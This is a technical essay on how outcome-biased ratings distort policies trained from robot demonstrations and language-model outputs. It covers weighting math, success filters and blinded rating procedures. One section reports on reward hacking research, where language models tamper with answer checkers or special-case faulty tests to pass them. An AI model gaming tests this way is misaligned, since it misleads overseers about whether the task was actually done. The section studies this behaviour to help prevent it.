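The experiment would be harder to run with video than with text. Baron and Hershey could change the ending of a story and leave every other word alone, but a video of a bowl being dropped may differ from one of a bowl being stacked even before the drop. A simulator could avoid this by replaying identical commands and changing only a chance factor near the end, such as how slippery the bowl is. For written reasoning, the experimenters could give two groups the same steps and tell one group that the answer was right and the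 other that it was wrong, provided the annotators couldn't easily check for themselves. Both versions would probably be cheap compared with collecting the labels.

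## What does an outcome-driven label do to the learned policy?

An outcome-driven label makes the policy more likely to copy actions that happened to turn out well. How much this matters depends mainly on the rule that turns labels into training weights. Luck cancels out over many recordings under some rules, but under others the policy learns to favor risky actions or gets too little training on hard cases.

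No published experiment appears to have compared a policy trained on ratings from people who saw the outcome with one trained on ratings of the same recordings from people who didn't. The evidence therefore consists of calculations about the weights and training experiments with mostly computer-generated labels.

### From a rating gap to a training weight

A common rule weights each recording by exp(rating/τ), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power rating/τ. The engineer chooses the temperature τ, and a lower temperature makes the weights differ more.

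In the replication of the bypass case, people rated the same decision 1.10 points higher after a success than after a death. The successful version therefore gets exp(1.10) = 3.0 times the weight of the failed one with τ = 1, nine times with τ = 0.5, and 1.7 times with τ = 2.

Suppose a training set contains one operation that went well and one decision not to operate that went badly, and the raters would otherwise rate both decisions equally. With τ = 1, a flexible policy operates on 75% of such patients. If the operation had gone badly and the decision not to operate had gone well, it would operate on 25%.

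As with the success filter, a larger set removes most of this effect. With a hundred recordings of each choice and an 80% success rate for both, the average weight is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 for both, and the policy picks each choice half of the time. In the earlier toy data, the average weights are 2.84 for operating and 3 for not operating, so the policy operates 49% of the time, about the same as with the filter. The bias does little harm here because every choice has many recordings and luck affects the choices to nearly the same degree.

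### A bonus for risky actions

Luck doesn't cancel out the same way when one action is riskier than another. The following model is an original illustration, not a published result.

An action has an average outcome q, which stands for its decision quality, and its outcomes vary around q with a standard deviation of σ. A single outcome is q + σε, where ε is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fair rater gives the decision the label q. A rater with outcome bias puts a share b on the outcome and the rest on q:

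label = (1 − b) q + b (q + σε) = q + bσε

The average label is still q, because ε is zero on average. But the weight is exp(label/τ), and the average of exp(cε) is exp(c²/2), not 1. Here c = bσ/τ, so

average weight = exp(q/τ + b²σ²/(2τ²))

The term q/τ rewards quality. The term b²σ²/(2τ²) rewards spread alone, so it acts as a bonus for risky actions.

The example compares a safe action (q = 0.6, σ = 0) with a risky action (q = 0.5, σ = 0.5) at τ = 0.25. The safe action is better on average, and its weight is always exp(2.4) = 11.0. The last column assumes that both actions are equally common in the recordings.

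| Share b on the outcome | Average weight of the risky action | Risky-to-safe ratio | How often the policy takes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 1 | 54.6 | 4.95 | 83% |

A coin flip shows where the bonus comes from. Suppose the risky action ends in 1 or 0 with equal probability, which gives the same average and standard deviation. With b = 1, a win has a weight of exp(4) = 54.6 and a loss has a weight of 1. Their average is 27.8, whereas a label of 0.5 would have a weight of 7.4. The loss can't offset the win because weights can't fall below zero, while a win's weight can be very large.

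The ratio in the coin-flip version is 2.5 instead of 4.95. A bell curve allows outcomes far above 1, which produce very large weights, but a real rating scale has a maximum. The table therefore overstates the bonus for bounded scales.

Some engineers want this effect. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) describes agents that learn to cross a grid next to a cliff by maximizing an exponential function of their score. The agents walk close to the cliff when the risk parameter is positive, keep away from it when the parameter is negative, and are roughly neutral when the parameter is near zero. In the label model, b/τ acts as a positive risk parameter. So if the raters reward luck, an engineer who lowers τ only to select more strictly for quality also makes the policy more willing to take risks.

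The average weight can mislead in a small dataset because a few recordings account for most of it. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures how many equally weighted recordings a weighted set is equivalent to. In this model, it comes to N exp(−b²σ²/τ²) for N recordings of one action. For a hundred recordings of the risky action, that is 37 at b = 0.5 but only about 2 at b = 1. A policy trained on them at b = 1 mostly copies the one or two luckiest attempts, and if the set contains no very lucky attempt, the bonus may not appear at all.

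Engineers often cap the weights to limit this. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026), which trains an agent on advice from an imperfect vision-language model, caps its weights of exp(advantage/τ) at 20. Its advantage estimates, like RECAP's, come from a model that learns from many attempts, which reduces the effect of luck in any one attempt.

How much a cap helps depends on how large the weights are before it is applied. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) notes that, without a cap, subtracting the same amount from every label in a situation leaves the policy unchanged because it scales all the weights there equally. If the engineer subtracts 0.55, the average label of the two actions, the lucky coin flip has a weight of 6, and a cap of 20 does nothing. A cap of 2, the value that Yan and colleagues used, reduces the risky-to-safe ratio from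 2.5 to 0.86, which is still above the 0.67 that fair labels would give.

### How much bias would it take?

In this model, the risky action overtakes the safe one when

b > √(2τ × difference in quality) ÷ σ

With the numbers above, that is √(2 × 0.25 × 0.1) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.45.

Human raters seem to be well below this. If a good and a bad outcome stand for the two ends of the rating scale, b is about 0.18 in the replication and 0.11 for the Rotterdam supervisors. These values raise the risky-to-safe ratio slightly, from 0.67 to 0.72 and 0.69 respectively. By contrast, b is 1 when an engineer uses the outcome itself as the quality label. This suggests that treating outcomes as quality scores distorts a policy much more than ordinary human bias does, although the comparison depends on how accurately the rating scales are converted to b.

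Ordinary bias can still matter when the weights are very sharp. At b = 0.18, the temperature would have to fall from 0.25 to about 0.04 for the risky action to overtake the safe one. Bias can also matter at τ = 0.25 when the two actions are almost equally good, but the loss is small because the bonus can outweigh a difference in quality of at most 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. I'd worry about a loss that small only if the policy repeats the decision many times, or if the scale gives a rare disaster the same lowest mark as an ordinary failure.

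In some cases the bias does no harm. If chance plays no part in the outcome, σ is zero and so is the bonus. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a situation, the policy learns that action whatever the weights are. If a rater gives every recording in a situation an extra point, this multiplies all the weights there by the same factor, so the policy still prefers the same action.

### Rules without the bonus

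An engineer could weight each demonstration by its label, q + bσε. The average weight is then q, which doesn't depend on b or σ, so the risky-to-safe ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 however biased the rater is.

This rule separates good actions from poor ones less sharply than exponential weights do. It also fails when a label is negative, because a negative weight would push the policy away from the action without limit. Replacing negative labels with zero restores part of the bonus. In the example with b = 1, about 16% of the risky action's labels are negative, and setting them to zero raises the ratio from 0.83 to 0.90.

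A success filter has no bonus for spread either. It keeps each action in proportion to how often that action succeeds:

new share of an action = old share × its success rate ÷ overall success rate

In the earlier example, where good decisions succeed 80% of the time and poor ones 40%, the filter raises the share of good decisions from 50% to 66.7% and the policy's success rate from 60% to 66.7%.

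Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a policy that imitates successes exactly in this way can't have a lower success rate than the policy that produced the data. For a single decision, the relative gain equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. In the example this is 0.04 ÷ 0.36, or about 11%, matching the rise from 60% to 66.7%.

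When all the actions succeed about equally often, filtering for successes barely changes the policy. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and imitating the successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Almost all of these successes are due to luck, so copying them is safe but has almost no benefit.

Russo's guarantee assumes unlimited data and a policy that fits the data perfectly, and it covers only the success rate. If the flag leaves out something people care about, such as the five extra years of life after the bypass operation, the policy can get worse in that respect while its success rate rises.

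Successful recordings also contain more good luck than the policy will have in use. Suppose operators pull parts from a tangled bin, and sometimes a part comes loose at the first tug. The filter keeps those attempts more often than the ones in which the part sticks. The policy copies the operators' actions but can't reproduce their luck, so it encounters stuck parts more often in use than in training. Russo shows that the possible loss grows with this mismatch. Text generation has no such mismatch, because each word follows the previous ones without chance events in between.

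### High quality bars and lucky winners

A filter that requires a high score, rather than just success, can favor risky actions again. The table shows how many recordings of the earlier safe and risky actions would pass each of two thresholds.

| Share b on the outcome | Threshold 0.55: safe | Threshold 0.55: risky | Threshold 0.8: safe | Threshold 0.8: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
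| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 0% | 12% |
| 1 | 100% | 46% | 0% | 27% |

At a cutoff of 0.8, every recording that passes shows the worse action, whether the bias is moderate or complete, because the safe action is reliably good but never rated highly enough to pass.

Russo found the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 options. One option had an average score of 0.9 with little variation, and the others averaged 0.5 with widely scattered scores. Moderately high thresholds worked better than a filter that kept recordings in proportion to their score, because the best option passed reliably and the others mostly didn't. When the threshold was too high for the best option to pass, the filter selected volatile options for their occasional high scores, and performance fell below that of the original policy.

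The problem was already known for policies that take a desired score as an input, as Yan and colleagues' robot policies do with their quality tags. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) used a small gambling task to show that such policies can go wrong even with unlimited data. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half of the time, but its average reward is −2.5. The recordings contain these two actions and a third, also a gamble, in equal numbers.

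When the engineer asks for a score of 1, the policy takes the certain payment two thirds of the time and the losing gamble one third of the time, for an average of −0.17. The share of attempts that score 1 has risen from 50% to 83%, as Russo's result predicts. But the examples the policy imitates leave out the recordings in which the gamble lost, so the policy never learns how much the gamble can lose.

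As a remedy, Paster and colleagues sort the recordings into groups that reflect what the agent did and carry no information about chance events, then replace each recording's score with its group's average. They compared the two scoring methods on three tasks where the best possible result is 1.

| Task | Each recording's own score | Average score of its group |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
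| Connect Four against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Later work has confirmed the problem and found limits to some of the fixes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that asking a policy for a high score selects actions with a good best case instead of a good average. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that in games against an adversary, a high score may only mean that the opponent played badly. An earlier method scored each action by its worst case against the opponent, but that score is accurate only when the game has no random events.

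The scores in these experiments came from the tasks themselves, so b was 1 by design. The experiments show what would happen if human grades depended only on outcomes. A moderately biased rater would cause a weaker version of the problem.

### Hard cases disappear

The success filter that kept more cable recordings than tangled-bin ones can also reduce the share of hard situations within a single task, which are the ones a policy most needs to learn from. Suppose operators record 100 attempts from hard starting positions, of which 20% succeed, and 100 from easy ones, of which 90% succeed. The filter keeps 20 hard attempts and 90 easy ones, so hard starts fall from 50% of the data to 18%, even if every success flag is correct.

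Biased ratings have the same effect, but weaker. In the table below, a success gets three times the weight of a failure, as in the replication with τ = 1, and the rater would otherwise rate all the attempts equally.

| | Hard starts | Easy starts | Hard starts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts recorded | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Attempts kept by a success filter | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Total weight with biased ratings | 140 | 280 | 33% |
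| Total weight after subtracting the average rating for each kind of start | 112 | 104 | 52% |

The last row applies a correction from *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023). Weights based on total score favor recordings with lucky starting positions, so the correction subtracts the score expected from each start. A success from a hard start then gets a large weight, and a failure from one is penalized only slightly. Estimating the expected score requires enough attempts from similar starts, which are easier to collect in a simulator than in a few dozen robot recordings.

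Losing hard cases matters partly because a policy learns from limited data and uses the same parameters for every situation. Training adjusts those parameters mostly for the common situations.

Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, measured the loss in vision-language models trained on their own successful answers. A model wrote several answers to each of 7,980 math problems with images. The researchers kept the answers with the right final result, trained the original model on them, and repeated the cycle five times.

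The original problems were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but after filtering, the easiest level made up 51.1% of the data and the hardest had almost vanished. Over the five rounds, problems that the model always solved made up a growing share of the data. The model's answers to the hardest problems also became 56.5% shorter, falling to 136 tokens, which suggests that it had stopped working through them.

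Training on the filtered answers was still much better than no training. With eight answers per problem, one model's average score on three sets of test problems rose from 31.2 to 41.0. Repeating the remaining answers until every solved problem appeared equally often raised the score to 42.8. In this experiment, the loss of hard cases reduced the possible gain of nearly twelve points by about two.

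Repetition can't help with problems that the model never solves. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) reports a similar loss in text-only language models. When the researchers supplied a correct solution for each unsolved problem, performance declined less, at least when the model had only one or two tries per problem. The equivalent in robotics would be to ask an expert to record more demonstrations from the starting states where operators usually fail.

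Computers checked the answers in both studies, so neither measures human bias. A rater who ignores difficulty would still have the same effect on the data, and an engineer who sees only the final scores could not detect it.

### Robots trained on the best recordings

In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a strict quality filter on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm carried a tray of wine glasses from one table to another, and quality meant keeping the tray level. In the other, it picked up cans from a conveyor belt, and quality meant speed. A formula computed quality in both tasks from the robot's movements.

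The researchers compared two ways of using the quality scores. The filtered policy learned from only the best 20% of the successful recordings. The tagged policy learned from all of them, each with a quality label from 0 to 3, and the researchers ran it with the label set to the highest in use. After each round, they added the robot's new successes to the data and trained again.

With the wine glasses, the filtered policy improved in the first round of retraining but got worse in the second. On the conveyor, it started at 8.3 cans a minute, about the same as a policy without a filter or tags (8.2), and fell to 6.3. The tagged policy reached 13.0 cans a minute, and its success rate with the wine glasses rose from 30.7% to 42.0%.

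Kang and colleagues think the filtered policy had too few examples of the situations it encountered. That is plausible, since the wine task started with 50 successful recordings, and a fifth of that is 10. But they didn't test the explanation directly, for example by training a policy on an equally small random sample. The results are averages over only three repetitions of the procedure.

A stricter choice of examples hurt the tagged policy too. In a simulated task, Kang and colleagues divided the recordings into 4, 8, 16 or 32 quality levels and always asked the policy for the best level. With 4 levels, the robot succeeded in 70.3% of its attempts and took 139 steps on average. With 32 levels, it took 112 steps but succeeded in 28.1% of its attempts.

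Biased labels caused none of this damage, since a formula assigned the scores. If accurate scores can leave a policy with too few examples, a biased rater makes the problem worse by giving some of the few places in the top fifth to lucky recordings. Tags limit this harm because they keep unlucky recordings in the data.

In the wine task, human operators dropped a glass or otherwise failed in 332 of their 382 attempts, and Kang and colleagues filtered out all of these failures before anyone scored quality. But keeping failures isn't automatically better, since performance got worse when they added failed robot runs as low-quality examples. An engineer would first have to find the parts of a failed run that are worth copying.

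### Good outcomes that teach a bad process

A label that covers only the outcome can also let bad methods into the data. The clearest examples come from language models, which can sometimes pass a test by cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking, or getting the reward without doing the task.

Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment in which a model can either solve a math problem or tamper with the program that checks its answer. They trained models to imitate example solutions, then trained them further with rewards. When as few as 1% of the examples contained cheating, the models learned to cheat, and the cheating reappeared and increased during the reward stage. A success flag that relies on the checking program would mark those examples as successes.

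*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a less alarming result in the same environment. Although 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, models that only imitated them cheated little and hardly improved at the math. A model trained only with the faulty reward quickly learned to exploit it, whereas a method that combined the reward with the demonstrations improved accuracy and produced almost no cheating. Bad examples can thus have little visible effect on a policy that only imitates, and whether they matter seems to depend on later training.

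*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a case in which cheating increased even though the checker's verdicts were right, unlike in those experiments. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, got coding problems that each included one incorrect test, so it could pass every test only by writing a special case for the incorrect one. Under instructions that encouraged this, it cheated 28% of the time.

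The researchers then discarded every answer in which the model cheated and trained it on the honest ones, without the instructions that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the retrained model cheated more than before. Half of the reasoning texts that came with the honest answers mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In some, the model considered cheating and then solved the problem properly. The label recorded only how these attempts ended, so training also reinforced the thinking that had nearly led to cheating.

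Filtering alone did not cause this. When the researchers trained on the same honest answers but kept the original instructions, the model cheated less. Cheating rose only when the instructions were missing, so the model learned to think about passing tests without being prompted to. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same data, though more than if the instructions had been kept. The post says this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

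The training set had only 146 answers. In comments on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, its lead author writes that she checked many of them by hand and removed two or three cheating answers that the automatic judge had missed. One reader suggested that the filter had mostly kept problems on which cheating was difficult, where a model might talk about cheating without doing it. The author replied that the model had ten tries at each problem, so it often gave at least one honest answer even where cheating was common.

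Training on the answers without the reasoning would show whether the reasoning caused the increase, and the author agreed that this would be a valuable test. If the increase disappeared, a rater could have prevented it by reading the reasoning, but not by checking only the final code.

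## Which rating procedures keep process and outcome apart?

Blinded rating keeps process and outcome apart best. The rater scores a decision before learning the outcome, or without ever learning it. In the other procedures, raters usually see the outcome, and engineers try to limit its influence with instructions, narrower questions or a formula. Some of these procedures help, but several have the outcome built into their scoring rules.

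### Telling raters to ignore the outcome

Adding a one-sentence warning to the instructions takes almost no effort. Much of the evidence on whether such warnings work comes from law, where jurors in a negligence case must judge how foreseeable an injury was even though they know it happened. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reviews experiments that warned mock jurors about hindsight, and most of the warnings failed. Kamin and Rachlinski reminded people that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. Mandel told people who were judging whether an invention had been obvious to avoid using hindsight. Neither instruction reduced the bias.

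In lawsuits against auditors, Lowe and Reckers describe the effect of outcomes as robust in *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations*, but a stronger warning did reduce it. Clarkson and colleagues compared several instructions in *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (2002). The mild one defined hindsight bias and mentioned that researchers had found it in jurors' evaluations of auditors. Clarkson and colleagues describe this instruction as only weakly effective, and Conklin counts it as a failure. The stronger one added that jurors know things the auditor couldn't have known, such as a later recession, and that using them is "certainly inappropriate and unfair". It reduced the effect significantly.

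Unlike the mild warning, the stronger one names the facts to set aside and explains why using them is wrong. Either difference could explain its success. Instructions for rating demonstrations could do both, for example by telling raters that the operator couldn't see the wet patch on the bowl, so a slip caused by it shouldn't lower the score. Explaining the reason seems worthwhile because most people in the bypass replication thought outcomes should count. But the few who thought they shouldn't were also biased, so persuasion is unlikely to be enough.

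Conklin suspected that the warnings failed because the mock jurors had already read the facts. He gave 132 online participants one of two short cases, about a political rally that led to two killings or a practical joke that injured an elderly person. Half of them first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of an event once they know it happened. They were also told to try to read the facts as someone who didn't know the outcome would. Warned participants put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for unwarned participants.

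That is a large difference for one paragraph of text, but the experiment had no group that judged the cases without knowing about the injury. If such a group would have said 30%, the warning removed about half of the bias, and if it would have said 50%, the warning overcorrected. Conklin also didn't give another group the same warning after the facts, so the wording may have mattered more than the timing. He measured likelihood, so the result applies to hindsight bias and not necessarily to the direct effect of an outcome on ratings.

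Another method is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. Since 1977, studies outside the law have found that this reduces hindsight bias. In legal settings, it made no difference to practicing judges, but mock jurors who ranked the likelihood of alternative outcomes did show less bias. Conklin dismisses written tasks because a court is unlikely to allow them. An annotation tool doesn't have this restriction, so it could require raters to write down another way the attempt might have ended before they enter a score. This would take perhaps half a minute per recording.

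### Making raters answer for their reasoning

Clarkson and colleagues found that stressing the seriousness of the evaluation reduced the effect of the outcome. They suggest that the bias may be partly motivational. A team could apply this by telling raters that they will have to explain their scores to a reviewer. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiment changed only what people read.

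If a reviewer checks whether the recordings that raters scored highly were successes, raters will learn to follow the success flag. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to compare each rater's reasons with the recording without seeing the ending, since a reviewer who knows the outcome may share the bias. Asking raters for reasons without checking them probably does little, since writing comments didn't change the Rotterdam supervisors' scores.

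### Drawing attention to the decision-maker's reasons

Raters may also rely on the outcome because they haven't thought about what the decision-maker was trying to do. In *Overcoming the Outcome Bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested whether making intentions more prominent helps. According to Aiyer and colleagues, the bias shrank when people focused on the intentions before rating a decision, especially one that several people had made jointly.

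This result needs more caution than most because one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of research fraud. The paper has a page on Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators record who collected the data for their joint studies, though a page there is not a finding of misconduct. Anyone relying on the experiments should check that page and the journal for notices, but an independent replication would be better evidence.

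Brownback and Kuhn's experiment gives another reason for doubt, because people punished bad luck even when they could see the agent's effort. The two results don't contradict each other, since seeing the effort is different from having to think about it. But attaching the operator's reasons to a recording is unlikely to help much alone.

If a team collects operators' reasons, it should do so before the attempt, because knowing the outcome may influence an explanation given afterwards. For example, it helps the rater to know beforehand that an operator plans to grip a bowl by its rim because the side looks wet. However, recording a plan for every attempt slows down collection, and operators can't put into words the reasons for much of their skilled movement.

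### Withholding the outcome

Some courts withhold the outcome by splitting a trial in two. In the first part, jurors hear only what the defendant did and decide whether it was negligent. They learn about the injury and set the damages only if they find negligence. Conklin reports that defendants win more often in split trials, as we would expect if hiding the injury reduced bias, but that studies of the bias itself have had mixed results. Jurors can guess that someone was hurt, because otherwise there would be no trial. The injured person may also have to testify in the first part, perhaps in a neck brace. Split trials also require some witnesses to appear twice.

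Results can also bias peer review at scientific journals. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Emerson et al. in which reviewers received made-up manuscripts that were identical except for the findings. They were more likely to recommend publication when the findings were positive. In a Registered Report, reviewers judge the question and the methods before the results exist, so the results can't influence that judgment.

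Blinding has worked well in the laboratory, where the experimenter controls what people know. It kept luck from affecting rewards in the Tilburg experiment and made punishments more responsive to effort in Brownback and Kuhn's.

An engineer can hide the outcome of a robot recording by cutting the video, so rating one is more like a laboratory study than a court case. The cut should come at an event that occurs in both successful and failed attempts, such as the gripper opening over the lower bowl. If the engineer cuts failed attempts just before the failure but lets successes run to the end, the length of the clip will reveal the outcome. The engineer also has to remove the success flag, the file name and any reaction from the operator. The set has to include failed attempts too, or raters will know that everything they see succeeded.

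Cutting a recording at the point where the gripper opens over the other bowl doesn't hide earlier failures, such as the robot dropping the bowl halfway across the table. The engineer can divide every recording into short segments and have the rater score each one before seeing the next. The rater then scores the approach before seeing the drop, though the drop may still affect the scores of later segments. Showing the segments to different raters would prevent that, but it would take more people and give each of them less context.

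The main argument against hiding the ending from raters is that it also hides evidence about things the camera didn't show. A team can get both a blind score and one that uses this evidence by having raters score before they see the ending, locking that score, and having them score again afterward.

The question raters answer at the cut also matters. *MONA* (2025) proposes training AI systems on an overseer's approval of each action, and it distinguishes kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The overseer can approve an action because they predict it will help, let the system finish the task in a simulator and judge the consequences, or wait for the real outcome. The researchers consider the first option quite safe, but they say the second gives up most of the method's benefits and the third is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

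*MONA* is about systems that find harmful ways to earn a reward, not about luck, but the first kind of approval also suits blinded raters. At the cut, a rater could estimate how many of ten attempts would succeed if the operator continued from that point. The estimate takes expected outcomes into account, as a judgment of decision quality should, and chance events after the cut can't affect it.

### Marking parts of a robot recording

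Scoring a recording in parts limits how many action ratings a single outcome can affect. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a procedure for long robot tasks, such as assembling a model airplane in nine subtasks. Annotators mark where each subtask ends and whether it succeeded. Within each subtask, they also mark stretches of "suboptimal" movement, such as holding a screw at the wrong angle, and "regressed" movement, such as dropping it. Unmarked movement counts as normal.

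A formula then turns these marks into a progress curve:

progress = (completed subtasks + progress within the current subtask) ÷ number of subtasks

If the robot has finished six of nine subtasks and drops the screw during the seventh, progress falls back to 6/9. It rises to 7/9 once the robot picks up the screw again and inserts it. Progress grows 20 times faster during normal movement than during suboptimal movement.

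To test the procedure, 12 annotators marked 100 recordings using different methods. Two reviewers then checked whether each annotation followed the rules without needing revision.

| What annotators provided | Accepted without revision | Minutes of work per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Movement quality only | 90% | 1.4 |
| Subtask boundaries only | 96% | 1.1 |
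| Boundaries and movement quality | 90% | 1.5 |

The combined marks took about 40% less time than numerical scores, and annotators made fewer mistakes with them. A reviewer's acceptance of an annotation doesn't measure outcome bias, though. The annotators could see how each subtask ended, and if a later drop made an annotator see the earlier movement as clumsy, a reviewer would still accept the annotation as long as it followed the rules.

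The formula itself also depends on outcomes. When an attempt ends in a marked drop, the movements before the drop keep credit for up to 95% of the subtask. But when the last attempt reaches the end of a subtask that the annotator has marked as failed, the formula sets progress to zero for that whole attempt. Suppose two operators insert a screw equally carefully, and the annotators mark no faults in either attempt. If one subtask succeeds and the other fails, the first progress curve rises from 0 to 1 and the second stays at 0.

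Cao and colleagues trained a model to predict these curves and used its predictions to weight the actions in training. In one test, they took 12 new robot recordings for each of two assembly tasks and added them to 20 human demonstrations. All the robot recordings were successful, so a success flag would have given them the same weight. The policy trained with progress weights assembled the airplane in 9 of 12 attempts and a model car in 8 of 12, compared with 6 and 5 for plain behavioral cloning. Differences this small could easily be chance, but the policy trained with progress weights did better on both tasks.

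### Marking the steps of a mathematical solution

The same approach works for written reasoning, where a marker judges each step of a solution as well as the answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) did so on harder problems. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Lightman and colleagues' system trained on step feedback solved 78% of a set of competition problems, substantially more than the one trained on outcomes.

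Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which they trained scoring models on the same solutions and changed only the labels. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Labels that judged the whole solution came second, and labels from checking the final answer came last. Checking the final answer passes solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning, although the researchers warn that the problems they used may exaggerate this weakness.

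A larger model supplied the step labels in that comparison, so the comparison shows how useful step labels are but not whether human markers avoid outcome bias. It matters whether human markers know the final answer, because a marker who knows that an answer is wrong may search until they find a step to blame, and one who knows it is right may pass an invalid step, such as crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Anyone who reuses a set of step labels should therefore find out what the markers could see.

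An annotation tool could reveal one step at a time, record a mark before showing the next, and withhold the official answer. This slows the marker down and makes it harder to understand a step whose purpose becomes clear only later. A good mathematician could still work out the answer, but would probably find the faulty step as well.

Step marking may matter more outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expected feedback on steps and feedback on final answers to agree more closely in math than in other domains, and found that models trained on final answers came close to matching feedback on steps. In math, a wrong method rarely produces the right answer, so a correct answer is good evidence of a correct process. When luck plays a larger part, as when a robot grips a wet bowl, an outcome label would be a worse substitute for a process rating.

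The name "process reward model" can be misleading. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that these models, which score steps, don't have to learn from judgments of steps. If the labels come from counting how often continuations from each step reach the right answer, the model still scores steps by their outcomes.

### Scoring the process from sensor data

A formula that reads only the robot's movements can't be impressed by a success. Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, present one called SPECTRA. They start with 30 successful demonstrations of a task, scripted in a simulator with varied starting positions. At each stage of the task, SPECTRA measures how the objects and the gripper sit relative to one another, and finds the directions in which the demonstrations hardly vary. A peg about to enter a hole, for example, always lines up with it, whereas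 its path across the table can differ. A new attempt incurs a cost when it deviates too far in one of the directions that matter:

Q = exp(−average cost ÷ 2) × γ

The score Q runs from 0 to 1. The last factor, γ, is 1 if the objects end up in the right place and 0 if they don't, so every failed attempt scores 0 however good the movement was. Leaving out γ gives a process rating, which Genua and colleagues calculate to show where an attempt went wrong.

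The study compared SPECTRA with human judgment on 105 simulated runs by three policies, and 81 of the runs succeeded. Fifteen people rated each run from 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect). They didn't know which policy had produced a run, but they could see whether it succeeded. The table shows the rank correlation between each automatic score and the average human rating, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

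| Automatic score | All 105 runs | The 81 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| A score based on learned task progress | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Shorter path of the gripper | Not compared | 0.42 |
| Smoother motion | Not compared | 0.33 |

The second column, which covers only successes, is the better test of a process score. Both the raters and SPECTRA put failures at the bottom by rule, which raises their agreement without any judgment of process. If the raters placed all 24 failures below all 81 successes, a score that recorded only success or failure would correlate with their ratings at about 0.73 over the full set. SPECTRA's 0.81 over the full set is therefore weaker evidence that it measures process than its 0.61 among successes.

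The human raters also agreed less when failures were excluded. The reliability of a single rater's scores fell from 0.82 to 0.58, though the average of all 15 raters' scores still had a reliability of 0.95. The close agreement among the Eval-Actions experts may also come partly from scoring whether the task succeeded. A team that wants to know whether its raters can judge process should calculate their agreement separately for successes and, if it has enough of them, for failures.

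SPECTRA mainly measures precision. For closing a drawer, its correlation with the ratings of successful runs was only 0.22, compared with 0.54 for smoothness. SPECTRA needs rigid objects, accurate tracking of their positions and a task simple enough to script, and it penalizes good strategies that the scripted demonstrations don't contain. Bad luck can also affect the score if it moves the objects, because a can that slides on a wet patch leaves its expected position just as it would after a careless push.

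In a small test of using scores to choose training data, Genua and colleagues recorded 180 human-operated demonstrations of each of two tasks, all of which looked successful. For each task, a policy trained on the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. Policies trained on 100 random demonstrations succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at one task and 6 of 10 at the other. Each policy was trained only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance variation in training.

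Scores from sensor data can also favor success through their weights. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, compute five labels between 0 and 1 for short stretches of simulated robot movement, and combine them like this:

score = (0.35 × progress + 0.30 × goal correctness + 0.20 × manipulation + 0.15 × stability) × (0.35 + 0.65 × safety)

Progress and goal correctness, which depend most on the result, make up 65% of the first bracket. A careful, safe movement that makes little headway, rated 0.3 on progress and goal correctness and 1 on the other labels, scores 0.545. A clumsy movement that reaches the goal, rated 1 on progress and goal correctness, 0.3 on manipulation and stability, and 0.6 on safety, scores 0.559. These weights make sense for choosing useful training examples, which is Kong and colleagues' aim. Someone who needs a process rating could use the manipulation,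 stability and safety labels separately.

### An audit that a dataset builder could run

A team can measure its own raters' outcome bias by showing them the same decisions with randomly chosen outcomes. It prepares two versions of each clip, one that ends well and one that ends badly, ideally by replaying the same commands in a simulator. Each rater sees one version of each clip, with about as many successes as failures. The team mixes these clips into ordinary work, because raters who recognize a test may be more careful. The average rating after success minus the average after failure is the shift caused by the outcome.

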